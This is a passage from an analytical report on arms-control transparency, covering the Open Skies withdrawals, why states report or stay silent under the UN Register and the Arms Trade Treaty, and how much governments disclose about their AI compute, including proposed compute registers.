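Critics also said that Russia benefited more than the United States, and some suspected it of using the flights to map American infrastructure for future attacks. The Moscow Times (2020) quotes the charge that Russia had "weaponized the treaty". Supporters answered that the United States had flown over Russia and Belarus 201 times since 2002. The Carnegie Endowment says only 12 per cent of Russia's flights were over the United States, which would be about 78 of 646.

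The value of an Open Skies flight depends on what a country can see without it. Russia's satellites are worse than America's, so Russia probably learned more from each mission. But the American claims do not fit together well. If commercial satellites could replace the flights for the United States, Russia could also buy or collect similar pictures of American bases, as RUSI points out, and leaving would protect very little.

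The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, two researchers in Hamburg, called the American exit an important loss for NATO allies in Europe, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites. Sixteen former senior European officials asked Washington to reconsider and urged European governments to stay in the treaty whatever Washington decided. Eleven European governments, including those of France and Germany, promised to keep applying the treaty and called on Russia to lift its restrictions, according to Janes.

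American officials said they were working on a way to share other imagery with allies. This would have replaced some of the treaty's pictures, but allies would have depended on what Washington chose to release and might have been unable to publish it. Under the treaty, an ally could order a copy of any picture taken by any party, or send its own officers to take one.

After the United States left the treaty, its allies could still fly over Russia, but they no longer had American-collected images or a partner with a large quota. The greater loss came a year later, when Russia also left and ended their right to those flights.

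### Russia's withdrawal

Once the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, while American allies could still fly over Russia. Moscow feared that these allies would pass their pictures to Washington and close American bases in Europe to Russian flights. On 12 November 2020 the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said the other parties must give legally binding written confirmation that they would do neither.

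The first demand addressed a real gap in the treaty. Its article on data gives every party a right to the images and restricts their use to the treaty's purposes, but does not mention states that are not parties. The second demand was for governments to repeat a promise they had already made, since the treaty opens their whole territory to observation flights.

Russia then moved quickly, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. On 11 December it proposed new data rules to the commission, which planned to discuss them on 25 January. On 22 December it told the other parties that it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted its draft in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to continue talking. Russia announced its decision to withdraw on 15 January, ten days before the planned discussion.

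Several explanations fit these events. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the United States for upsetting the balance of rights and obligations, and other parties for putting "bloc discipline" above peace. According to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis, Moscow cared more about equal status with Washington than about security. The analysis argues that written guarantees could not have stopped a secret transfer of the pictures, which would have added little to what American satellites already showed. It also criticises the Europeans for not taking Russia's concerns seriously and for waiting in the hope that Biden would rejoin or Moscow would back down.

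The status argument is persuasive because Russia tied its decision to only one country. For months its diplomats said Russia might change course if the United States clearly signalled that it would return. In a memo of 31 March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining would send Russia the "wrong message", and on 27 May it told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin. Russia's parliament had nearly finished approving the withdrawal by then, and President Putin signed the law on 7 June.

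Russia had also made flights difficult before it left. In late 2020 it introduced quarantine rules for visiting teams that made missions essentially impossible on the treaty's timetable. It similarly cited Covid-19 when it later refused Vienna Document inspections. In 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, who had headed its delegation, refused to send Russia's military data because it would reach Ukraine. Russia had also objected to Open Skies on the grounds that information shared with many states would reach a hostile one.

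Hiding preparations for the invasion of Ukraine was probably not Russia's main reason for leaving, because Moscow began the process 13 months before the invasion and offered to stay if the Americans returned. But its withdrawal did prevent Western observation flights from photographing those preparations. Western aircraft had photographed the Russian side of the border with Ukraine about 20 times in 2014, but they had no right to fly there in January and February 2022.

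### What the remaining parties do

The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 parties and shows only the United States and Russia as having withdrawn. Ukraine is still a party. Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies* reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry called the flights and the exchange of information with partners an important source for judging the military situation.

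Russia estimates that the treaty now covers about 80 per cent less territory, and the remaining parties have few places left to observe. Of the 32 parties, only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine are outside NATO, which Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Unarmed observation aircraft cannot fly over a war zone, which rules out much or all of Ukraine.

Bosnia has therefore become a regular destination. ATV's *Njemački vojni avion će danima nadlijetati BiH* (2026), Mondo's *Njemački „erbas“ od ponedjeljka nad BiH* and RTV SLON's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026), all local news reports, give these dates for flights there:

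| Dates | Led by | Taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 21–25 July 2025 | France | – |
| 18–22 May 2026 | Germany | Croatia, Czechia, France, Hungary |
| 31 August–4 September 2026 | Canada, with Germany | Norway, Sweden |
| 7–11 September 2026 | Romania | Belgium, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Spain |

In the three 2026 missions, 14 NATO countries planned to photograph Bosnia, a small state that threatens none of them. The flights keep crews trained and the rules in use, and they probably reassure Bosnia's government of its partners' interest. They provide almost no information about the military danger that most of these countries worry about. They also rely on shared equipment. Canada used a German Airbus A319 that entered service for Open Skies after the two withdrawals, while Romania flew an old Antonov.

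Belarus is the remaining party that NATO governments would most like to observe. In 2021 Russia expected it to leave too, but at a review conference in October 2025 its delegate said it would stay. Belarus has no observation aircraft because it used to fly with Russia under their joint quota. According to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, Minsk asked Germany and Romania about leasing one and was told that talks were impossible in the current circumstances. The delegate also complained that NATO countries had closed their airspace to Belarus. He did not mention the main reason those countries had cut off contact, which is that Belarus let Russia use its territory to invade Ukraine in 2022.

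## Why do states report, stay silent or withdraw?

Governments rarely explain a missing report because UNODA does not penalise silence, so researchers have to infer the reasons from who reports and when. A government may lack staff, be tired of filling in forms, face little pressure at home to be open, or fear exposing its weaknesses. It may also feel that it gets too little in return from other states, or have new leaders who dislike the agreement.

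### Staff and procedures

When governments do explain themselves, they mostly describe administrative problems. At a meeting on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2026, delegations blamed low reporting on too few people and weak institutions, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting. Nigeria, Norway and France described similar trouble gathering data for their own cabinets and parliaments, citing staff turnover, the volume of data and the mismatch between national and international weapon categories. They also said they had to balance transparency against national security and commercial secrecy.

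These accounts come from governments that attend such meetings, so they may not apply to governments that stay silent. The treaty's secretariat asked the parties why so few of them used its online reporting tools, and only 20 had replied by March.

The list of silent states supports the staffing explanation, though. Stohl and Bramlett counted 41 parties that had not filed their treaty reports for 2024 by 5 October 2025, and 26 of them are least developed countries or small island states. By the UN's lists, about 15 of the 72 parties that did report are also in these groups. So roughly 37 per cent of the parties in these groups reported, compared with 79 per cent of the others.

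Some wealthy governments, including France, Austria, Estonia and Hungary, had also not reported, although they have enough staff to do so. France and Austria had filed their previous year's reports late, so they are probably slow rather than unwilling.

Staff shortages explain the low level of reporting better than they explain its decline. According to United Nations figures published by the US State Department in March 2004, 16 of 53 African states sent the Register a report in 2003. By the end of 2019, only one of 53 had reported for 2018, according to SIPRI. African governments cannot have lost nearly all their capable officials in that time. More probably, officials were no longer asked for the report, or their ministries no longer saw much point in it.

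Outside help can give a state a reporting procedure, but regular reports can take longer. With SIPRI's support, Cameroon wrote a public manual, in English and French, on how to compile its treaty report, which the next official can follow when the person who knew the procedure leaves. Cameroon had filed at least once before, but by October 2025 it had not filed a report for 2024.

### Too many forms

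A European government may have to report the same arms sale to several organisations. *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Control* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020) covers the Register, the Arms Trade Treaty's annual report and an OSCE information exchange. UNIDIR notes that EU members must also report to the EU.

The box that lets the UN reuse a treaty report was almost an experiment on reporting fatigue, because it nearly eliminated the work of filing a second report. Participation in the Register then partly recovered, so many governments were evidently willing to publish their figures but didn't want to enter them twice. An analyst proposed a similar remedy for African reports on military spending, telling the news agency Inter Press Service that governments needed standard forms and fewer reports.

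Reporting fatigue cannot explain most of the silence, however. About 78 UN members had not joined the Arms Trade Treaty by October 2025, so they had one fewer report to write each year, yet only six of them had filed a Register report for 2024. These numbers support UNIDIR's doubt that technical help alone can increase public reporting.

### Do democracies report more?

Parliaments and journalists in democracies ask about arms deals, so one would expect democratic governments to report more often. James Lebovic studied this in 2006 using states' Register reports for 1992 to 2001. His data end just before participation peaked, so they cannot show why many countries that remained democratic later stopped reporting.

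Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* summarises newer, related work by Tobias Risse, which it calls the first global quantitative study of how a state's level of liberal democracy relates to its support for arms control. Risse found that democracies tend to be more supportive of conventional arms control, whoever designs the measure. They are more supportive of nuclear arms control only when other democracies initiate it.

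Supporting the Register is much easier for a government than reporting to it. In 1991, 150 states voted to create it, more than have reported in any recent year. A government can support transparency at the UN while its defence ministry submits no report.

Democracy seems a weak explanation for the decline in reporting to the Register. In 2003 all 22 Eastern European states reported, as did 27 of the 29 in the UN's group for Western Europe and other states, which includes countries such as Canada. By the end of 2019, only 49 per cent of European states had reported for 2018. The two groupings differ, and late reports would raise the 2018 figure slightly, but most of these countries were democracies throughout. France, Italy, Norway and Sweden are also democracies, and they now publish less than they did, according to the Arms Control Association.

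The evidence from the Arms Trade Treaty is also mixed. By October 2025 China had filed every report it owed, while Ghana, Cabo Verde and San Marino had never filed one. China keeps its treaty reports private, so a country's political system may affect who can read its reports more than whether it files them.

Research on government debt suggests that governments are more open when they benefit from it. *Democracy, public debt transparency, and sovereign creditworthiness* concludes that transparent debt practices in developing countries do not depend on democratic government. Investors care about debt figures, so even an authoritarian finance ministry has a reason to publish them. Ministries get no comparable reward for reporting tank imports.

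### Fear of exposure

An importer's report reveals its own new weapons, while an exporter's mostly reveals what its customers have. If governments stay silent for security reasons, importers should therefore report less than exporters, and the evidence fits this. In Inter Press Service's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014), the arms trade researcher Paul Holtom said that exporters were generally more willing than importers to provide information. For 2012, exporters reported 760 battle tanks to the Register, while importers reported only 446. Differences in dates and definitions may explain part of this gap, but importers that did not report probably explain much of it.

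The Middle East fits the same pattern. Only one of its 15 states had reported for 2018 by the end of 2019, although several of its governments are rich, buy many weapons and could easily pay someone to report them. Most of the region's governments are also undemocratic, so security is not the only possible explanation. But Israel, a democracy with hostile neighbours, reported every year for a time, then stopped, and later resumed. In another study, summarised by the Peace Research Center Prague, Risse found that smaller powers facing stronger rivals were less supportive of arms control.

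#### Coe and Vaynman's argument

A government can have good reasons to refuse openness even when it has no plan to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let each other inspect everything because inspections also reveal information that would help an enemy attack. This would explain why rivals run expensive arms races when they could reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because full inspections could remove that fear.

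In their model, one state can arm secretly and a rival can try to detect it. The rival offers rewards, such as a better settlement of their dispute, as long as it sees no cheating. In simplified notation, the first state will keep a deal only if:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

- **S** is the value that a deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict. It is the most that the rival can offer as a reward.
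- **λ** is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period.
- **τ** is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- **G** is what the state would gain from its new weapons, compared with what it would get if the rival caught and punished it.
- **k** is the cost of the effort.
- **δ**, a number below 1, is the weight that both sides put on the next period.

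The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Better detection raises the left side, so for any temptation there is a minimum level of τ that makes a deal trustworthy. Satellites and spies may be enough to reach that level, but if they aren't, the state has to open itself to inspection.

Opening up may also improve the rival's chances in a war. Above some level of openness, the rival would do better to break the deal and attack. A deal is possible only if the rival needs less openness than that to trust the state. Suppose the rival needs a 60 per cent chance of catching cheating, but inspections that thorough would show it where the state's air defences are weak. If the state can safely allow only enough access for a 40 per cent chance, no deal will satisfy both of them. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness carried no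 military risk, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an appendix, they get similar results when both states can arm and inspect each other.

#### Evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman rely on Gregory Koblentz's study of captured recordings, in which Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Many American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded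 in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They made no such agreement on armies or air forces, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. In 1933 the minister in charge of the navy worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

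During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American officials instead proposed access to a single production site and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Both sides then accepted inspections.

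Coe and Vaynman's argument fits much of what happened to the European agreements. By the end of 2022, Russia and Ukraine each had reason to fear what the other would learn from an accurate list of their units. A refusal to share data therefore doesn't prove that a government is planning an attack, and a government that reports openly may have little to lose.

#### How far the argument reaches

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both governments must be open to a deal before they can discuss how to verify it, and that today's rivals probably are not. If that is right, better sensors will not help much.

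Other scholars emphasise ambition and domestic politics. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that states also negotiate to gain an advantage over their rivals. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. They also argue that domestic hawks oppose deals because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy them. This is plausible, but some hawks would probably oppose any deal with an enemy.

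The Iraqi case is also disputed. Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists, argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no programmes. Coe and Vaynman answer that American investigators did establish this after the invasion, at modest cost. But those investigators worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so their success does not show that Saddam could have offered the same access and remained in power.

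Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, but not how much of that arming resulted from fear of exposure.

Finally, the theory concerns agreements to limit weapons, whereas the Register, the Vienna Document and Open Skies mainly share information. A list of tank imports reveals much less than an on-site inspection, but it brings a smaller benefit because the rival doesn't promise to build fewer tanks in return. Governments should therefore be most willing to declare what their rivals can already count. This fits their habit of reporting tanks and withholding missile numbers. Technology with both civilian and military uses, such as AI chips, is harder to count from outside. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such technology affects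 the prospects for co-operation.

### What a state gets back

A state may accept some exposure if it sees its rivals' data in return. The trade-off can be written as a simple rule:

report while r × B > C

Here r is the share of rivals' holdings that the state expects to see in return, B is the value of seeing all of them, and C is what the state loses by exposing its own. The example below uses invented countries and numbers. Five rival states report their tanks to one another, and each values full information about the others at B = 10. The last four columns give r × B as states leave one by one.

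| State | Tanks | C | All report | Norland leaves | Estmark leaves | Sundria leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 400 | 5 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Estmark | 200 | 6 | 10 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Sundria | 200 | 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | – |
| Tolvia | 100 | 3 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Corland | 100 | 2 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

At first every state reports, because the full benefit, B = 10, is more than any state's cost. Then a new government in Norland stops reporting for reasons of its own. Estmark can now see only 400 of its four rivals' 800 tanks, so r falls to 0.5 and r × B to 5. That is less than Estmark's cost of 6, so it stops reporting too. Sundria can then see only 200 of its rivals' 800 tanks, so its benefit falls to 2.5, below its cost of 4, and it also stops. Tolvia and Corland can now see only each other's tanks, so they stop as well.

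The result depends on which state leaves first and on small differences in cost. If Corland had left first, the other four would have continued reporting, because Corland has only 100 tanks. If Estmark's cost had been 4.5 instead of 6, it and the other remaining states would have stayed after Norland left.

Russia's departure from Open Skies resembles Estmark's, because the American exit had just left Russia unable to observe its main rival under the treaty. Russia could make a similar argument in 2023, when Ukraine announced that it would withhold its Vienna Document data, though Russia had already stopped accepting inspections.

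But neither exit led to a collapse. Fifty-four of the 57 Vienna Document states sent their data for 2023, and 32 countries remain in Open Skies. Most of them are allies, so they lose little by being open and will report even when they learn almost nothing in return. They may also want to keep a promise or avoid being blamed as Russia was. Exits seem to spread between rivals but not among allies, which leaves an agreement with many members but little of the information they wanted most.

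The rule works less well for the Register. Its reports are public, so a silent state can read everyone else's without giving anything back. A state that wants information therefore has a reason to report only if it believes others would stop reporting if it stopped. Open Skies gave its members a stronger incentive to stay, because a country that left lost its right to make observation flights over the other members.

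### Changes of government

New leaders can also end participation without any change in the threat. Donald Trump was president when the United States left Open Skies and when it announced its withdrawal from the Register. But Joe Biden's administration, which took office between the two decisions, declined to rejoin Open Skies.

Russia's exits are harder to explain by a change of leader. Vladimir Putin was president when Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in 2007, left Open Skies in 2021 and withheld its Vienna Document data in 2023. His relations with the West changed much more over that period than Russia's leadership did.

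Voluntary reporting systems are the most vulnerable to a change of government because a new leader can stop reporting at once, but they also make it easiest for a later leader to resume.

### Does a legal obligation help?

The Arms Trade Treaty has legally required its parties to report since 2016, and its reporting rate has fallen as membership has grown. Stohl and Bramlett give these figures for reports filed by 5 October 2025:

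| Year of the transfers | Reports due | Reports filed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% |
| 2023 | 112 | 77 | 69% |
| 2024 | 113 | 72 | 64% |

The table exaggerates the decline, because governments had more than nine years to file their 2015 reports and only four months to file those for 2024. The Bahamas and Guyana, for example, sent their first reports in 2025, nine years after the treaty first required them to. When Stohl and Bramlett compared reports at the same point in the year, the reporting rate had risen from 58 per cent for 2023 to 64 per cent for 2024. By March 2026 the rate for 2024 had reached 68 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at the same stage a year earlier.

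No official reporting rate for 2025 transfers has been published, but Nijs had counted 70 treaty reports by 23 August 2026. The Gambia and Malawi owed their first reports this year, which would bring the number due to 115 and the rate to about 61 per cent. That is close to the previous year's rate, though this count was taken six weeks earlier in the cycle.

New members explain most of the long decline in the reporting rate. Of the 61 states that already owed a report for 2015, 83 per cent had reported for 2024 by March 2026, only slightly below the original 87 per cent. The overall rate was 68 per cent, which implies that only about half of the 52 later members had reported. According to the treaty's secretariat, many of these later members had no national system for controlling arms transfers when they joined.

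The treaty also seems to have helped the voluntary Register. By October 2025, about 54 per cent of the UN members that had joined the treaty had reported to the Register for 2024, compared with about 8 per cent of those that had not joined. The tick-box accounts for part of this gap. But even if none of the 35 states that published a treaty report and ticked the box would otherwise have reported to the Register, about 23 per cent of the treaty's members would still have done so.

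This comparison probably overstates the effect of legal obligation, because governments that favour transparency are more likely to join the treaty. The obligation has also produced more reporting to other governments than to the public. In August 2022 UNIDIR counted 63 treaty reports for 2021, but only 41 were public, almost the same as the Register's 40 at the time.

In the early 2000s, before the Arms Trade Treaty existed, the voluntary UN Register of Conventional Arms received more than 120 reports a year. Reporting can nearly stop even under a legally binding agreement. The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions requires its parties to report their arms purchases to the Organization of American States. The parties have received yearly reminders, including one in 2020, but SIPRI found no public record of any report since 2015.

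## What do states disclose about their AI compute now, and what declarations have been proposed?

Governments have no agreement to declare their AI chips to one another. Outsiders learn about state AI compute from government announcements, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and researchers who search for the rest. Several people have proposed registers or exchanges of information. The registers would mostly collect reports from companies and other chip owners, and the proposals that deal directly with armed forces leave out chips.

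### What governments announce

Governments usually want people to know about the civilian supercomputers they pay for. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) describe governments as much more open about their machines than companies, and most of the hardware costs they found in public sources were for public systems. For example, they report that the Summit supercomputer at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars.

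They also name France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose governments have begun investing in domestic AI infrastructure. Most of these projects are small compared with the leading American systems.

Announcements are weaker evidence than declarations because ministers often announce a machine long before anyone builds it. Some governments similarly report the arms exports they have authorised rather than those they have delivered. Pilz and colleagues found about 830,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in working systems worldwide and another 920,000 H100s in planned ones, so adding up announcements would more than double the number of chips in use. An announced cost may also be the planned price or include several years of running costs.

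Governments also choose what to announce, and they have no obligation to update their announcements. A minister who promises 10,000 chips needn't say two years later how many arrived. A defence ministry that reserves servers from a cloud company gains little by publicising the contract, so other states can infer almost nothing from its silence.

### Epoch AI's count of supercomputers

Most of the team behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. They built a dataset of individual machines in four steps:

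1. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and ran further searches country by country.
2. They used a language model to pick out the names and chip numbers of machines from more than 20,000 websites, which gave about 2,500 candidates.
3. They checked the candidates by hand and added machines from existing lists, research papers and searches by two Chinese-speaking analysts.
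4. They kept only machines with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time each one started operating.

The result was 726 machines, of which they used 470 to work out national shares.

Under the 1 per cent rule, the threshold rises as the largest system grows. In March 2025 the largest was Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip system, so a new machine needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents to be included. Pilz and colleagues expected the largest system to have about 3 million by June 2028 if growth continued at the same rate, which would raise the threshold to 30,000. Norland's Eastmere site, with 18,000 H100-equivalents, would therefore count if it opened in 2025 but not if it opened in 2028. A compute register would have to choose between a fixed threshold, which would bring in more and more small sites, and a moving one, which could exclude a data centre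 that matters a great deal to neighbouring countries.

#### How much did they find?

The team estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, based on comparing the chips they found with estimates of chip production and companies' purchases. Coverage varied widely by chip and by company. They found between 20 and 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s, but only about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. They found 43 per cent of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's.

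By this count, the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The shares cover only the machines the team found and are based on each machine's location, which may not be where its owner or users are. The team thinks the shares are roughly right because it could check them against other data.

The totals depend heavily on the unit. AI chips can work with longer, more precise numbers (16-bit) or shorter ones that they process faster (8-bit). The team's totals in H100-equivalents use the shortest format each chip supports and compare it with the H100's 8-bit speed. It also gives each country's 16-bit performance, which can be divided by the H100's 16-bit speed instead:

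| Location of the machines | H100-equivalents, shortest format | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | about 920,000 |
| China | 110,000 | about 190,000 |
| European Union | 50,000 | about 57,000 |

Both columns cover the same hardware, but the American lead over China falls from nearly eight times in one to less than five in the other. Many of the chips in China evidently gain less from low-precision arithmetic than the H100 does. If governments ever negotiated a conversion table for a compute register, the United States and China would have reason to prefer different columns.

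#### How much belongs to governments?

Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the machines' total performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The share held by public owners fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the rest had mixed ownership. By the 16-bit measure, the public share in 2025 would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

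This is the closest thing to a public figure for state AI compute, but it counts universities as public owners, which makes it too high, and leaves out chips that governments rent from companies, which makes it too low. Governments also publicise their machines more than companies do, so the public share of all existing machines is probably below 15 per cent. That argument works for science ministries, but the researchers could find only what had been published, so they could not estimate what intelligence services own.

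### Later counts

Epoch AI has since retired this dataset, which it renamed *GPU clusters*, and now directs readers to a newer database of data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes how its researchers use satellite images and building permits to estimate the size and construction dates of these sites. By September 2026 the new database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute.

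Satellite images can reveal something about data centres whose owners publish little. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But satellites, like the cameras on Open Skies flights, can't show who is using the chips.

Epoch AI also tracks who owns the chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the largest American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers as owners, but does not list governments separately. Epoch AI reports that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at that point.

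These figures leave about 6 million H100-equivalents for all other companies and every government combined. This is a rough ceiling on what governments own, and the true figure must be far lower. Governments could use more than this, because they can rent chips from the five companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also distinguishes ownership from use, and notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

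### Why some of the Chinese data is private

Researchers who publish this kind of information can lose their sources. Pilz and colleagues did not explain how they found Chinese machines, because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware. Epoch AI releases its Chinese data without names or links and rounds the numbers to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Other governments can still judge the overall size of China's computing power from the public data, but they can't check any particular entry.

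### The TOP500 list

The closest existing thing to a voluntary compute register is the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November since 1993. To enter, an owner runs LINPACK, a program that measures how fast a computer solves linear equations, and submits the result with a description of the hardware. Governments own many of the machines, but the list is not an agreement between states, and owners are not obliged to take part.

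An entry can reveal more than a speed. It usually names the type of AI chip and the total number of processing cores in those chips, which is enough to estimate how many chips the machine has:

number of chips = total accelerator cores ÷ cores in one chip

If a TOP500 entry lists 500,000 accelerator cores and each chip has 100 cores, the machine has 5,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues tested this method on machines whose chip counts they already knew, then used it to estimate the counts for others. A government laboratory that enters the TOP500 for prestige therefore publishes most of what Norland's proposed declaration would contain.

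#### Why China stopped submitting machines

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions. The United States worried that the Chinese military was using the machines, so it added the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. In 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting any systems to the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues presume that the owners wanted to avoid scrutiny and further sanctions. This fits the timing, but it is an outside inference about their motives.

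The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. An owner with smuggled chips now has a strong additional reason not to describe its hardware in public.

Outsiders still learned a good deal about Chinese machines, though in less detail. The table gives the leading AI supercomputers on selected dates, as Pilz and colleagues identified them, with H100-equivalents measured in 16-bit performance:

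| Date | Leading system | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 3,492 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 6,008 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 14,566 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24,576 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

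The researchers could estimate OceanLight's performance and number of chips (about 108,000), but not its power or cost. They also added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, then more again for 2024. Their coverage stayed between 10 and 20 per cent of an outside estimate of China's total throughout. The end of Chinese submissions therefore seems to have reduced what outsiders know about particular machines more than it distorted the total. But the missing 80 per cent or more of Chinese computing power could include the most sensitive systems.

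The Chinese case differs from silence about arms imports because the owner of a Chinese supercomputer could lose access to American parts by disclosing the machine. A state that reports its tanks to the Register reveals something about its strength, but reporting them doesn't let a rival take them away.

#### Companies and the wrong test

Companies also stay off the TOP500 because running LINPACK takes up computers and engineers that could be doing paid work, and because cloud companies prefer to hide the size of their systems from competitors. As a result, the list misses many of the largest AI machines.

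LINPACK is also a poor measure of AI capacity because it uses 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than AI systems need. By this test, Microsoft's Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku, a Japanese research supercomputer that has no AI chips. On 8-bit arithmetic, which modern AI increasingly uses, Eagle is almost seven times as fast. A state that truthfully declared its computers' LINPACK scores could therefore still leave its neighbours badly misinformed about its AI capacity.

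### Proposals for a register of compute

The Global Compute Registry is the proposal closest to a UN Register for computing power. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the G7 should help found an International Compute Governance Consortium. Any state could join, and Behrens and colleagues say the scheme needs countries such as China to work.

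Each owner of a large computing cluster in a member state would have to report:

- its location and capacity
- any transfer of the cluster, especially to a country outside the consortium
- whom it allows to use the cluster, and for what, after checking who they are

The consortium would publish a yearly report on how much compute exists in the world and how fast it is growing. The proposal does not specify a minimum size for a large cluster.

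The proposed duty to report would apply to "any entity" and is meant to gather information on both the public and the private sector, so a government laboratory would have to report. The proposal doesn't mention military or intelligence systems. Its plain wording would cover a defence ministry's cluster, but governments would probably ask for an exemption before joining, and the proposal offers no arguments against one.

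The proposal is also meant to solve a different problem from arms declarations. Behrens and colleagues worry about dangerous AI models, which companies are the most likely to train, and they want standards for the safe use of compute. They cite as a precedent President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required owners of large clusters in the United States to report the clusters' location and total capacity to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even while it was in force, it gave other governments no information about those clusters.

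Pilz and colleagues similarly suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report their largest supercomputers and total infrastructure, since officials increasingly lack data on the computing power in their own countries. They also suggest that governments could collect intelligence on other countries' computing power. This would help a government understand its rivals, but it would not make those rivals trust it more.

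#### Following individual chips

A register could also track each chip, an idea that people interested in AI governance have discussed online. The manufacturer would give every AI chip an identifier and report it to an international non-profit body. When someone sold the chip, the buyer would confirm the sale and the register would record the new owner. Cloud companies would report who was renting their chips, and owners would report lost or destroyed chips. Small buyers, such as gamers, would be exempt.

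Such a register would fill a gap that the Global Compute Registry might leave. Because manufacturers and cloud companies would do much of the reporting, a defence ministry's purchases and rentals could appear there even if the ministry itself reported nothing. A worried neighbour would value this, and the ministry would object to it for the same reason. The options for who could read the data range from letting each government see only the chips in its own country to publishing everything, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with the locations of nuclear power reactors. The first option would not build confidence between states.

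The proposals differ in who reports and in whether they would cover a government's own chips:

| Proposal | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Military compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compute Registry | Owners of large clusters | An international consortium | Not addressed |
| Register of individual chips | Manufacturers, buyers and cloud companies | An international non-profit body | Covered in principle, if governments allow it |
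| Miotto's measures | Governments | Other governments | Military AI, but not chips |
| Puscas's suggestions | Governments | Other governments or the public | Military AI, but not chips |

### Miotto's case for the Vienna Document

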